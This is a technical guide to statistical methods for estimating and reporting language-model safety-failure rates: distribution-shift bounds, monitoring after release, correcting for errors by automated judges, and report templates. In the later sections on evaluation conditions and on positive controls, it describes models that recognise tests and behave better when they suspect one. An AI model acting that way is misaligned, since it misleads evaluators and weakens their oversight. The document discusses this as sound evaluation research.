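A worst subpopulation may be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple example about laboratory tests in which the worst 20% corresponds to doctors who test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The worst fifth in the 400-prompt evaluation is similarly unrealistic, since it describes a service whose users send only category C requests.

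Thams and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to name the variables that could change and to limit how far each can move. For a yes-or-no variable, they add a parameter s to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In the example, the odds that a prompt belongs to category C are 1 to 4. If those odds might double or halve, s lies between −0.69 and 0.69. Doubling the odds raises C's share from 20% to 33%, and if A and B keep their relative sizes, the failure rate rises to 7.5%. Halving the odds lowers the failure rate to 5%. The worst case within these limits is therefore 7.5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. In a bootstrap, the evaluator must find the worst value of s separately for each resample, while keeping the limits on s fixed.

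The parameters can depend on other variables. The odds of a category C request might change by different amounts in short and long conversations, for example. With several parameters the search becomes difficult, because the failure rate can have several peaks and the largest weights make it noisy. Thams and colleagues replace the failure rate with a quadratic approximation around the source distribution. With a single category the approximation is

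failure rate ≈ r + s q(1 − q)d + (s²/2) q(1 − q)(1 − 2q)d

where r is the observed failure rate, q is the category's share and d is the difference between its failure rate and that of the other prompts. Here q is 20% and d is 11.25 points. The approximation gives 7.5% when the odds double, which is correct, but 11.0% instead of 10.5% when they grow sixfold. It is meant for small shifts. In a test on a classifier that guesses gender from images, it found more damaging shifts than a search with importance weights.

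The result is easier to defend than a worst-subpopulation estimate because a reader can dispute each limit separately. But it covers only the changes the evaluator thought of. If users start phrasing category C requests more persuasively, no value of s represents that change.

### Limiting the distance between distributions

A third kind of worst-case bound allows any change at all, provided that the target distribution stays within a certain distance of the source. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

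H² = 1 − sum over all kinds of prompt of √(source share × target share)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. C-RAG was developed for language models that look up documents before answering, but its bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With a large sample and yes-or-no labels, the target failure rate is at most

r + H²(2 − H²)(1 − r) + 2H(1 − H²) √(2 − H²) √(r(1 − r))

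The second term is exactly the rise in the failure rate if a share H²(2 − H²) of the traffic consists of prompts absent from the evaluation and the model fails on all of them. At H = 0.1, this share is about 2%. The third term covers changes in how common the existing failures are. The bound thus allows for a few entirely new prompts, unlike a limit on importance weights.

The bound is very cautious. If the category mix changes from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%, and nothing changes within the categories, the Hellinger distance is 0.17. The actual failure rate for that mix is 8.6%, while the bound is 22.7%. Even at a distance of 0.1, the bound is 14.5%. With 400 prompts and 90% confidence, C-RAG's allowance for sampling error adds at least 18 points. A bootstrap can make a smaller, approximate allowance by applying the formula to every resampled rate. This raises the upper end of the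 percentile interval for independent prompts from 8.5% to 18.1%.

Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation datasets. The loss measured how little a response overlapped with a reference text, so the test didn't involve safety failures. They created shifts by changing the weights of the test examples, so they could calculate H. The bounds held, rose roughly in proportion to H, and stayed informative up to H = 0.2. An evaluator who doesn't know the future prompts can't calculate H and has to assume a value.

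### Treating the shift as random

A worst-case estimate assumes that every change goes in the most harmful direction. *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2023) instead assumes that many small accidents of data collection made some cases a little too common in the source and others a little too rare, with no tendency to favour failures.

To see what this does to a failure rate, divide the target distribution into m small, equally likely regions of prompts and outcomes. In the source, region j is more or less common by a random factor W_j, with mean 1 and variance v. If p_j is the failure rate in region j and r is the target failure rate, then

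source rate − target rate ≈ (1/m) × sum over regions of (W_j − 1)(p_j − r)

Each factor is as likely to help as to hurt, so the difference is zero on average. Its variance is v/m times the variance of p_j between regions. Very small regions contain almost only failures or almost only passes, which makes the variance of p_j equal to r(1 − r). Adding the ordinary sampling variance gives

variance of the observed rate = r(1 − r) × (1/n + τ²), where τ² = v/m

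The shift therefore multiplies the usual variance by 1 + nτ². A bootstrap over prompts captures only the 1/n part of this variance, because every resample comes from the same shifted distribution. The evaluator can correct for this by multiplying the distance between each resampled rate and the observed rate by √(1 + nτ²).

If τ² is 1/400, the standard error for the 400 independent prompts rises from 1.19 to 1.68 percentage points, and the interval widens to 2.7%–9.3%. With 40,000 prompts from the same source, the standard error would still be 1.19 points, ten times what the simple formula gives. The proofs in *Calibrated inference* cover shifts about as small as the sampling error. Jeong and Rothenhäusler believe the method is also useful for larger shifts, but haven't analysed that case formally.

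### Estimating the strength of a random shift

Random category weights, discussed earlier, required an arbitrary choice of how much the mix varies. Here an evaluator can estimate the variation from data, because under the model the factor 1 + nτ² is the same for every average computed from the prompts. The evaluator can measure this factor on quantities whose target values are known and apply it to the failure rate.

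Suppose that the evaluator knows the average prompt length among users, the share of prompts in Spanish, and eight other such features. For each feature, calculate

z = (source average − target average) / (standard deviation / √n)

The average of z² is 1 without a shift and 1 + nτ² with a random shift. If the ten features are uncorrelated with each other and with failures, and their z² averages 4, the standard error of the failure rate doubles to 2.4 percentage points. Because ten features give only a rough estimate of this increase, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.23, from the t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and runs from 0.7% to 11.3%.

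Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, use such differences to check the model. They compared the sales records of one shop with those of nine others, after transforming the variables to remove correlations. The standardized differences were roughly normal but more spread out than sampling error alone would produce, as the model predicts. An evaluator can plot the same differences for prompt features. A few extreme differences among many ordinary ones would suggest that something specific had changed.

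Several prompt sets can also reveal the strength of the shift. Suppose that four teams each write 400 prompts for the same kind of use, and the failure rates are 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Pooling all 1,600 prompts and ignoring their origin gives 6%, with an interval of 4.8% to 7.2%. Jeong and Rothenhäusler use the spread between K estimates instead:

average ± t × (spread between estimates) / √(K − 1)

The spread here is 2.24 points, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. With three degrees of freedom, t is 3.18, so the interval is 1.9% to 10.1%. When the sets are weighted equally, this is the ordinary t interval with the prompt set as the unit, so it follows the same logic as resampling families.

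The estimates must all be of the same target rate. Categories A, B and C wouldn't qualify, because their true failure rates differ. The sets should also be prone to different errors. If all four teams worked from the same list of known jailbreaks, their results would agree closely and the interval would be narrow, but a bias in the list would affect all of them equally.

### When a shift isn't random

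Attackers look for prompts on which the model fails, so the factors W_j in the formula for the difference between source and target depend on the failure rates p_j, and the average difference is no longer zero. Suppose attackers come to account for 5% of traffic and succeed 80% of the time, while other users still see a 6% failure rate. The overall rate rises to 9.7%. Prompt length and language may hardly change, and in that case the estimate of τ² would not reflect the increase. Widening the interval around 6% doesn't solve this, because the interval would still be centered too low.

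The assumption also fails when the evaluator selects prompts deliberately. If a team kept only prompts that had made earlier models fail, the source rate, and so the centre of the interval, is probably too high for ordinary use. A deliberately chosen category mix isn't a random shift either. Comparing the example's mix of 50%, 30% and 20% with a target of 30%, 30% and 40% would inflate the standard error almost sevenfold and make the interval too wide to be useful. The evaluator should first reweight for such known differences and use the random-shift model only for those that remain.

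The best evidence that natural shifts behave this way comes from psychology. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. Predicting one site's result from another's, after reweighting for age, gender, education and similar traits, gave intervals that missed the actual result too often. People with the same traits still responded differently across sites, but on a standardized scale this shift was often no larger than the shift in the traits. Intervals that used this relationship had valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

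For a safety evaluation, this suggests using the measured shift in prompt features as a guide to the unmeasured shift in failure rates. But the sites were trying to copy the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues caution against applying the model when the recruitment strategy changes, for example from university students to middle-aged participants. Launching a chatbot for teenagers after testing it on prompts written by engineers seems closer to such a change.

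### How large a shift to allow

Every worst-case method needs a limit, and evaluators rarely have an obvious one. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the question round. The evaluator states the highest acceptable failure rate y and calculates the smallest shift that would reach it. They measure shifts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the target average of log(target probability / source probability). The smallest one is

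smallest shift = maximum over λ of [ λy − log(average of e^(λ × loss)) ]

The distribution that reaches y multiplies each case's probability by e^(λ × loss) and rescales, so cases with higher loss become more common.

Suppose 10% is the highest acceptable failure rate in the 400-prompt evaluation. If only the category mix can change, the smallest shift that reaches 10% has a divergence of 0.28 and raises category C from 20% to 52% of traffic. A product team can discuss whether that is likely. If failures can also become more common within categories, a divergence of only 0.012 is enough. The conclusion that the failure rate is acceptable is therefore robust to changes in the mix but not to changes in failure rates within categories.

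A bootstrap can show how precisely the data determine the smallest shift that raises the failure rate to the 10% limit. At the upper end of the percentile interval for the failure rate, 8.5%, a divergence of only 0.0014 is enough to reach the limit. If a resample's failure rate is already above the limit, its smallest shift is zero. Namkoong and colleagues also prove that for losses with long tails, the estimate becomes less accurate as the threshold moves further into the tail, whichever estimator is used. The method can't account for prompts absent from the source, since any shift that includes them has infinite divergence.

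*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) suggests measuring the divergence between real datasets to judge what counts as large. Researchers have done this for national surveys, where two surveys may differ little in age but a lot in income. An evaluator could compare last year's prompts with this year's, or one country's with another's, and allow for a future divergence at least as large as the largest one found. If the only available logs come from an older product, the real shift could still be larger.

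Measurements on real user prompts show that these shifts can be substantial. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, published in April, divided English prompts from WildChat by date, type of user and place. In their framework, called LENS, they trained 81 models from three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) and used 57,600 evaluation prompts in total. A model trained on one group of prompts competed on another group's prompts against a model trained on data from that other group. GPT-4o chose the better response. MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, is close to 1 when they are alike:

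| Difference between groups | MAUVE | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Random samples of the same prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96. The paper's headline "average loss" of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in a performance score. LENS compares two models with different training data on the same prompts. It doesn't measure safety failures or show how one model's failure rate changes between prompt distributions, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

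The results are a reason not to set a limit from text similarity alone. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet models lost twice as often across types of user. The relationship between distance and performance evidently depends on what has changed, so even an accurate measurement of similarity isn't enough to determine how the failure rate will change.

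### Monitoring after release

Once the model has users, the evaluator can measure the shift instead of making assumptions about it. Some methods keep adjusting a threshold on a risk score as new prompts arrive. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied whether such a method should account for the similarity between prompts.

Each response receives a risk score between 0 and 1 after the system has set a threshold. A violation occurs when the score exceeds the threshold, and the goal is to keep the long-run share of violations at a target a, such as 10%. PromptShift-CRC works as follows:

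1. Give past prompts more weight if their sentence embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) are close to the current prompt's.
2. If the current prompt is unlike earlier ones, shift weight to the most recent prompts.
3. Set the threshold at a high quantile of the weighted past scores, so that a share of about a_t lies above it.
4. After seeing the score, replace a_t by a_t + γ(a − violation), where violation is 1 or 0 and γ is a small step size.

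A violation lowers a_t and so tends to raise the next threshold, while a response without a violation does the opposite. Because a_t can't leave a narrow range, the two kinds of step must nearly balance. After T prompts, the share of violations differs from a by at most

(max(a, 1 − a) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a = 10%, γ = 0.05 and 1,000 prompts, the bound is 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any sequence of prompts, including one chosen by an attacker, and for any weights, so we can't tell from the long-run violation rate whether the similarity weights help.

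The weights didn't help consistently in the experiments. Every online method reached its target, and DtACI, an older method that combines several step sizes, matched or beat PromptShift-CRC in most settings. The weighted method performed about as well as a simpler one that uses a medium-length window of past data, but it didn't require anyone to choose the window. The tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, on two question-answering benchmarks, and GPT-2, from 2019, on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the model, but the methods might compare differently on current systems.

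The violation rate can stay stable while the failure rate changes. If half of the responses became toxic, the threshold would rise until only about 10% of the scores exceeded it. The monitor should therefore trigger a review when the threshold passes a fixed limit. The method also needs a score for every response, which in practice requires an automatic judge.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines such a judge with a small number of human labels. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which, as Zhang and Rothenhäusler describe it, joins a small labeled sample to predictions on a larger unlabeled one. For a failure rate, the estimate is

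judge's failure rate on all traffic + average of (human label − judge's label) on the reviewed responses

Suppose people review 1,000 responses each week, chosen at random from a much larger number, and disagree with the judge on 2% of those they review. The weekly standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the human labels alone at a failure rate of 6%. A rise to 8.6% would then be detectable within a week. The reviewed responses must come from current traffic, because the judge may make different mistakes on new kinds of prompt. For the bootstrap, the evaluator resamples the reviewed responses, keeping each response's human and judge labels together.

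Repeated checks also need the Bonferroni correction described earlier. With 52 weekly checks a year, each check can have only about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a rise from 6% to 8.6% would still trigger the alarm. If the monitoring has no planned end, the evaluator can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed so that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true value.

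## Correcting for judge errors and reporting the result

The calculations so far assume that the judge labelled every response correctly. A judge that flags safe responses or misses unsafe ones shifts the estimated failure rate, and a bootstrap over prompts can't reveal the shift. An evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses and correct for them. Those error rates are uncertain too, so the corrected interval is usually wider.

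### Why resampling repeats the judge's mistakes

A bootstrap resample copies each prompt together with its label. If the judge wrongly labeled a villain's threat in a short story as a real one, the error appears in every resample that includes the prompt. The resampled rates therefore scatter around the rate of judged failures, not the rate of true failures, which are responses that careful human reviewers would count as unsafe under the same scoring rule.

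The judge's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it marks as safe. If sensitivity is 85%, specificity is 98% and the true failure rate is 4.8%, then 400 responses contain about 19 true failures and 381 safe responses. The judge catches about 16 of the failures and wrongly flags about eight of the safe responses, so it flags about 24 in total, as in the running example.

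In this case, an ordinary 95% interval around the judged rate contains the true rate about 87% of the time. With 4,000 independent prompts, coverage drops to about 10%, because the interval narrows but stays centred near 6%.

Judge errors distort some statistics more than they distort the average failure rate. Suppose a model never fails and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, independently. With ten responses per prompt, 18% of prompts would appear to have at least one failure. Ranking prompts by risk has a similar problem, because wrongly flagged responses move prompts up the ranking. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a related case from customer-service tests of AI agents, in which some of the answer keys were wrong. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, scores for how well agents could predict their own success improved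 for almost every agent.

### Deriving the correction

Let r be the true failure rate. Judged failures are either true failures that the judge caught or safe responses that it flagged, so

observed rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 6%, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98, the corrected rate is 0.04 / 0.83, or 4.8%. If specificity is 0.95, it is 0.01 / 0.80, or 1.25%. Lowering specificity by three percentage points cuts the estimate by almost three quarters. At a true rate of 1.25%, five of the 400 responses are unsafe, and about 20 of the 24 flagged responses are false alarms.

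Specificity matters so much because nearly all responses are safe, and even a small false-alarm rate among them produces many false flags. Lowering sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75, with specificity held at 0.98, would raise the estimate only from 4.8% to 5.5%.

The correction also changes how the categories compare:

| Category | Judged rate | Corrected, specificity 0.98 | Corrected, specificity 0.95 |
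|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0% | −3.75% |
| B | 6.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| C | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| All | 6.0% | 4.8% | 1.25% |

At a specificity of 0.98, false alarms would account for all four judged failures in category A. The correction raises category C's rate because the judge misses more failures there than it falsely flags.

A failure rate can't be negative, so the evaluator should recheck the judge's estimated accuracy. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge should have flagged about ten safe responses in category A, and the chance of four or fewer flags is about 3%. The judge may be more accurate on category A than on the other categories. The evaluator should keep the −3.75% when averaging the categories, because replacing it with zero would raise the overall rate from 1.25% to 3.1%. If the overall rate is negative, the evaluator should report it as zero.

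The formula is little use when the judge flags nothing, but dividing the exact upper bound on the judged rate by the judge's sensitivity still gives an upper bound on the true rate. This works because the judged rate is at least the sensitivity times the true rate. If the judge flags none of 400 independent prompts and its sensitivity is known to be 0.85, the bound rises from 0.75% to 0.88%.

### Resampling the human-labelled responses

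Sensitivity and specificity come from a calibration set, which contains responses that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that an evaluator measuring accuracy has to correct the judge's bias and build an interval that reflects the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. It notes that evaluations typically report the judge's raw figure without an interval.

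Calibration sets often contain few examples, especially of failures. Anglin gives the example of a classifier with an estimated sensitivity of 88%. The Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2% with 300 human-identified positive cases, and 71.9% to 95.5% with 30. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models as classifiers, Anglin found that fewer than half reported any uncertainty for such estimates.

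Suppose that the calibration set for the 400-prompt evaluation contains 100 true failures, of which the judge caught 85, and 200 safe responses, of which it passed 196. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Draw prompts or families from the evaluation as before, and compute the judged failure rate.
2. Draw 100 responses with replacement from the human-labelled failures and 200 from the human-labelled safe responses. Recompute sensitivity and specificity.
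3. Put the three numbers into the correction formula.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and replace a negative limit with zero.

If the calibration responses come in families, step 2 should draw whole families. If the calibration responses are a subset of the evaluation's responses, the two draws aren't independent, so the evaluator should resample the evaluation once, keeping any human label with its response, and compute everything from that resample.

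With m₁ human-labelled failures and m₀ human-labelled safe responses, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[ variance of judged rate + (1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

For independent prompts, this gives a standard error of 1.84 percentage points and an interval from about 1.2% to 8.4%. If the evaluator corrected the rate but treated the judge's accuracy as known exactly, the standard error would be 1.43 points. When the 24 judged failures cluster in 11 of 40 families, as in the earlier example, the interval for the corrected rate widens to roughly 0% to 10%.

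The formula also helps in deciding which responses people should label. Labeling another 600 safe responses would reduce the standard error for independent prompts from 1.84 to 1.55 points, while labeling another 300 failures would reduce it only to 1.83 because r² is tiny.

The choice of calibration responses also matters, because reviewing a larger share of flagged responses than of the rest distorts the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose people read all 24 flagged responses and a random 100 of the other 376. They confirm 16 of the 24 as failures and find one missed failure among the 100. In this reviewed set, the judge caught 16 of 17 failures and passed 99 of 107 safe responses. Putting those shares into the formula without adjusting for the uneven review gives a failure rate of −1.7%.

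This plan doesn't need the formula. The 16 confirmed failures are 4.0% of all responses, and a 1% failure rate among the other 94% adds 0.9 points, for a total of 4.9%. This estimate is a version of the prediction-powered method described in the previous section. The rate of missed failures is uncertain, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%. Even so, reading the flagged responses takes little effort, and 16 confirmed failures would show that not every flag was a false alarm.

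The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. Anglin notes that experts can reasonably disagree, and that analysts who don't want to treat either the human or the machine labels as the truth can report agreement between them instead. Agreement figures can't be used in the correction formula, however. If two reviewers often disagree, the evaluator can repeat the correction with each reviewer's labels and report how much the result changes.

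### When the judge's accuracy changes

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over many kinds of response, so they depend on the mix. Suppose the judge passes 99% of ordinary safe responses but only 89% of safe answers to borderline questions, such as how a well-known poison affects the body. Specificity is then 98% if borderline answers make up 10% of the safe responses, and 95% if they make up 40%.

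Now suppose users start asking more borderline questions while the true failure rate stays at 4.8%. The judged rate rises from 6.0% to 8.9%, and correcting it with the old specificity gives 8.3%. The model would seem much less safe, although only the judge's accuracy had changed. An evaluator who reweights results to a target mix should therefore estimate the judge's accuracy in each category, not just overall.

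Comparisons between models face the same difficulty. Suppose that two models both fail on 4.8% of prompts, but the judge's specificity is 98% for one and 95% for the other, which discusses the dangerous subject at length before refusing. The judged rates are 6.0% and 8.9%. Correcting both with a shared calibration set, where specificity averages 96.5%, gives 3.1% and 6.6%, which widens the false gap from 2.9 to 3.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says the main risk of sharing a calibration set is that the judge's accuracy differs across models. Separate sets avoid this risk, but the paper warns that they still introduce bias if the calibration responses differ from the test responses, and that its diagnostics wouldn't detect this. It also finds that corrections can become unstable when calibration sets are small.

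Some evidence suggests that language models struggle with borderline material. *DualChem*, a benchmark from Scale AI, contains 600 realistic chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports the company's finding that about 30 frontier models rated the severity of the questions significantly differently from experts. This result is only suggestive because the models rated questions rather than responses.

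Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, instead calculate an upper bound on a safety judge's total error rate, the share of responses it labels wrongly. The bound holds with 95% probability and can use the same labelled data that trained the judge. It loosens as more information is needed to describe what training changed, so they compressed those changes heavily. For one version of Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, sharing a single scaling factor across layers cut the description from 576 bits to 80. In tests with five classifiers, four benchmarks and two measures of error, this method gave the tightest bound in all 40 combinations.

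A bound on total error also limits the true failure rate, because the judged and true rates can't differ by more than the share of wrong labels. If a judge errs on at most 3% of responses, a judged rate of 6% over the whole source distribution means a true rate between 3% and 9%. But Lamb and colleagues' bound applies only while the model weights, method of choosing words, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same. Changing any of these means recomputing the bound with new labelled responses.

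### Other conditions that an interval holds fixed

The evaluated model's failure rate depends on the same conditions. Every resample reuses responses from one model in one configuration, so the interval doesn't include the effect of changing any of them:

| Condition | Why the failure rate could change | What to record or test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Providers may serve compressed weights or a shorter context | Version, provider and date |
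| System prompt, tools and filters | They change what the model sees and what reaches the user | Full text and whether filters were on |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and reasoning effort affect responses | Exact values |
| Training run | The same training with another random seed gives a different model | Several runs, if the developer has them |
| Judge | A new version or rubric changes its errors | Version, rubric and calibration results |
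| Recognition of tests | The model may behave better when it suspects a test | Signs of suspicion in the transcripts |

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that outputs can vary even with the temperature set to zero, for example because of how the provider groups requests for processing.

An evaluator can test many of these conditions by rerunning the prompts. If five plausible system prompts give failure rates between 3% and 12%, the report should include that range and the interval for each system prompt. Averaging the five rates would measure something different, and resampling the five system prompts as if they were a random sample of all system prompts would have the problem of too few units described earlier.

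It is harder to correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 60% of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those. An observed failure rate of 6% then means a rate of 15% on the prompts it doesn't recognize. The evaluator could count the transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but a low count is only weak evidence that the model rarely recognizes tests. According to the network's guide, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and measuring such unspoken awareness remains an open research problem.

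### What official guidance covers

NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, gives advice on reporting results, though it is not about safety-failure rates in particular. NIST opened the draft for public comment from January to March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Its voluntary guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not extending claims beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

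According to the Princeton researchers' comment, the draft's section on analysis separates response variation from prompt variation, as Miller's variance formula does. The draft warns that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can cause random or systematic differences. It also suggests considering results for individual items as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

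Results for individual prompts are especially useful. If the evaluator publishes each prompt's label and family, and not just a total such as 24 failures in 400, a reader can rerun the bootstrap with a different resampling unit, reweight the categories, or compare two models prompt by prompt.

The measurement network's guide is meant for third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The guide explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, even automated kinds such as refusal testing. It also excludes the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An evaluator therefore can't cite it as an official standard for safety-failure rates.

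Much of its advice still applies. Evaluators should check automated judges against human labels on a representative sample, keep the logs of both the model and the judge, and report uncertainty. The guide also tells evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to compute the final results on separate data. The same rule makes sense for judges. If a team revises a judge's rubric until the judge agrees with 300 human labels, those labels will overstate the judge's accuracy, so the team needs a fresh calibration set for the correction.

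ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, covers more kinds of evaluation. It asks for the judge's version and instructions, the extent of human checking, and confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. It warns that a language model used to count refusals may make systematic mistakes. It also treats overlapping intervals as a sign that two models may not differ, but the paired comparison described earlier is a better test.

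ISED also advises withholding details that could help attackers, such as successful jailbreak prompts, while still describing how the dataset was made. A team can do this and still report good statistics by publishing a code for each prompt in place of its text, along with the prompt's category, family and label. Trusted reviewers can check the text.

### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur offers a template designed for safety testing. It has 22 fields, which the evaluator fills in for each model and category of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety:

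| Subject | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| Test | Category of harm, threat, method of testing and what counts as one trial |
| Counts | Number of trials, number of failures in the same unit, and responses per prompt |
| Dependence | Correlation within families and effective sample size |
| Bounds | Exact upper bound, plus a second bound that models the clustering |
| Power | Smallest difference of interest, fixed in advance, and the chance of detecting it |
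| Strength of evidence | Required and achieved change in the odds, with failure rates for a known unsafe model and an acceptable one |
| Generalization | Distance from deployment prompts, consistency across rewordings, and results for unfamiliar attacks |
| Claim | The strongest claim the design supports, and whether failures may be too rare for any feasible benchmark |

The fields on power prevent the common mistake of treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of no difference. Kaur calculates that a benchmark with 520 prompts has only a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model, assuming independent prompts and a one-sided test.

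The known unsafe model serves as a positive control, because a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the test would also have missed an unsafe model. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no failures then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead finds failures in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides those odds by only 1.5, even though the attack succeeds just as often against unsafe models. Kaur stresses that when an expert adapts a hundred prompts to earlier responses, the whole campaign is one trial. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole campaigns.

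These two rates are hard to estimate. Few developers publish results for a positive control, and a model built to be unsafe may fail in more obvious ways than a model that behaves well only when tested. Kaur acknowledges that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

The template has no field for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the system prompt or the sampling settings, so an evaluator could fill in all 22 fields and still report failures that are mostly false alarms. NIST's draft and the network's guide cover the settings, and an evaluator can add the judge's calibration counts in one line.

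### Two failure rates in the Claude 2 card

Kaur illustrates the need for such details with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported that in four cases a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is a rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent.

The model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, which makes 1,640 responses in total. The numerator counts prompts, so the 1.2% is a rate per prompt. Calculating how often a single response is harmful requires the number of harmful responses, which the card doesn't give. Kaur considers the rate per response more relevant for deployment, because users receive responses.

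The published details narrow down the rate per response if we assume that a prompt counted as soon as one of its five responses was harmful. According to the card, about half of the responses were harmful in one of the four cases, which means two or three. The other three prompts had between one and five harmful responses each. The total is therefore between 5 and 18, and the rate per response is between 0.3% and 1.1%. This range could be wrong if prompts were counted by a different rule.

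Dividing the four prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is below that whole range, and the exact interval around it would be far too narrow. Even with the correct number of harmful responses as the numerator, the interval would need to come from resampling prompts, not individual responses. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each of the 328 prompts would have let readers calculate both the rate and its interval.

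Newer disclosures don't seem to have fixed the problem. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, including the Claude 2 card, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials, presumably the 4 in 328. None of the documents reported the correlation within groups of prompts or responses. Kaur plans to publish the full review separately, and nine documents can't represent every developer. But when a document gives a percentage without counts, readers can't check it with even the simplest formula.

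### A short report for the 400-prompt evaluation

For the hypothetical evaluation, a report could be as short as this:

> The team tested version 2.1 of the model through the developer's own service, with the standard system prompt, output filters on and a temperature of 1. It ran 400 prompts from 40 families once each, and the judge marked 24 responses as unsafe, a rate of 6.0% (95% Wilson interval 3.1% to 11.4%, adjusted for a correlation of 0.2 within families). Eleven families had at least one failure. On a separate calibration set, the judge caught 85 of 100 unsafe responses and passed 196 of 200 safe ones. Correcting for these errors gives a failure rate of 4.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0% to 10% from 10,000 resamples of the prompt families and the calibration responses. The interval reaches zero because false alarms could explain nearly all of the flags. Two reviewers will read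 the 24 flagged responses before the release decision. The judge flagged 4 of 200 responses in category A, 8 of 120 in B and 12 of 80 in C. The team chose these numbers of prompts in advance, and they don't reflect how often users make such requests. If 60% of user prompts belonged to category C and 20% to each of the others, with the same failure rates within categories, the judged rate would be 10.7% (about 1% to 20%). The team wrote all the prompts in August, in English and as single questions. The intervals apply to further prompts written in the same way, for this version and these settings. They don't cover longer conversations, other languages, deliberate attacks, or a change in the judge's accuracy on new kinds of response. Of the 400 responses, 31 mentioned a possible test, and the team doesn't know how often the model treated a prompt as a test without mentioning it. The data file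 lists the category, family and label of every prompt, but not its text.
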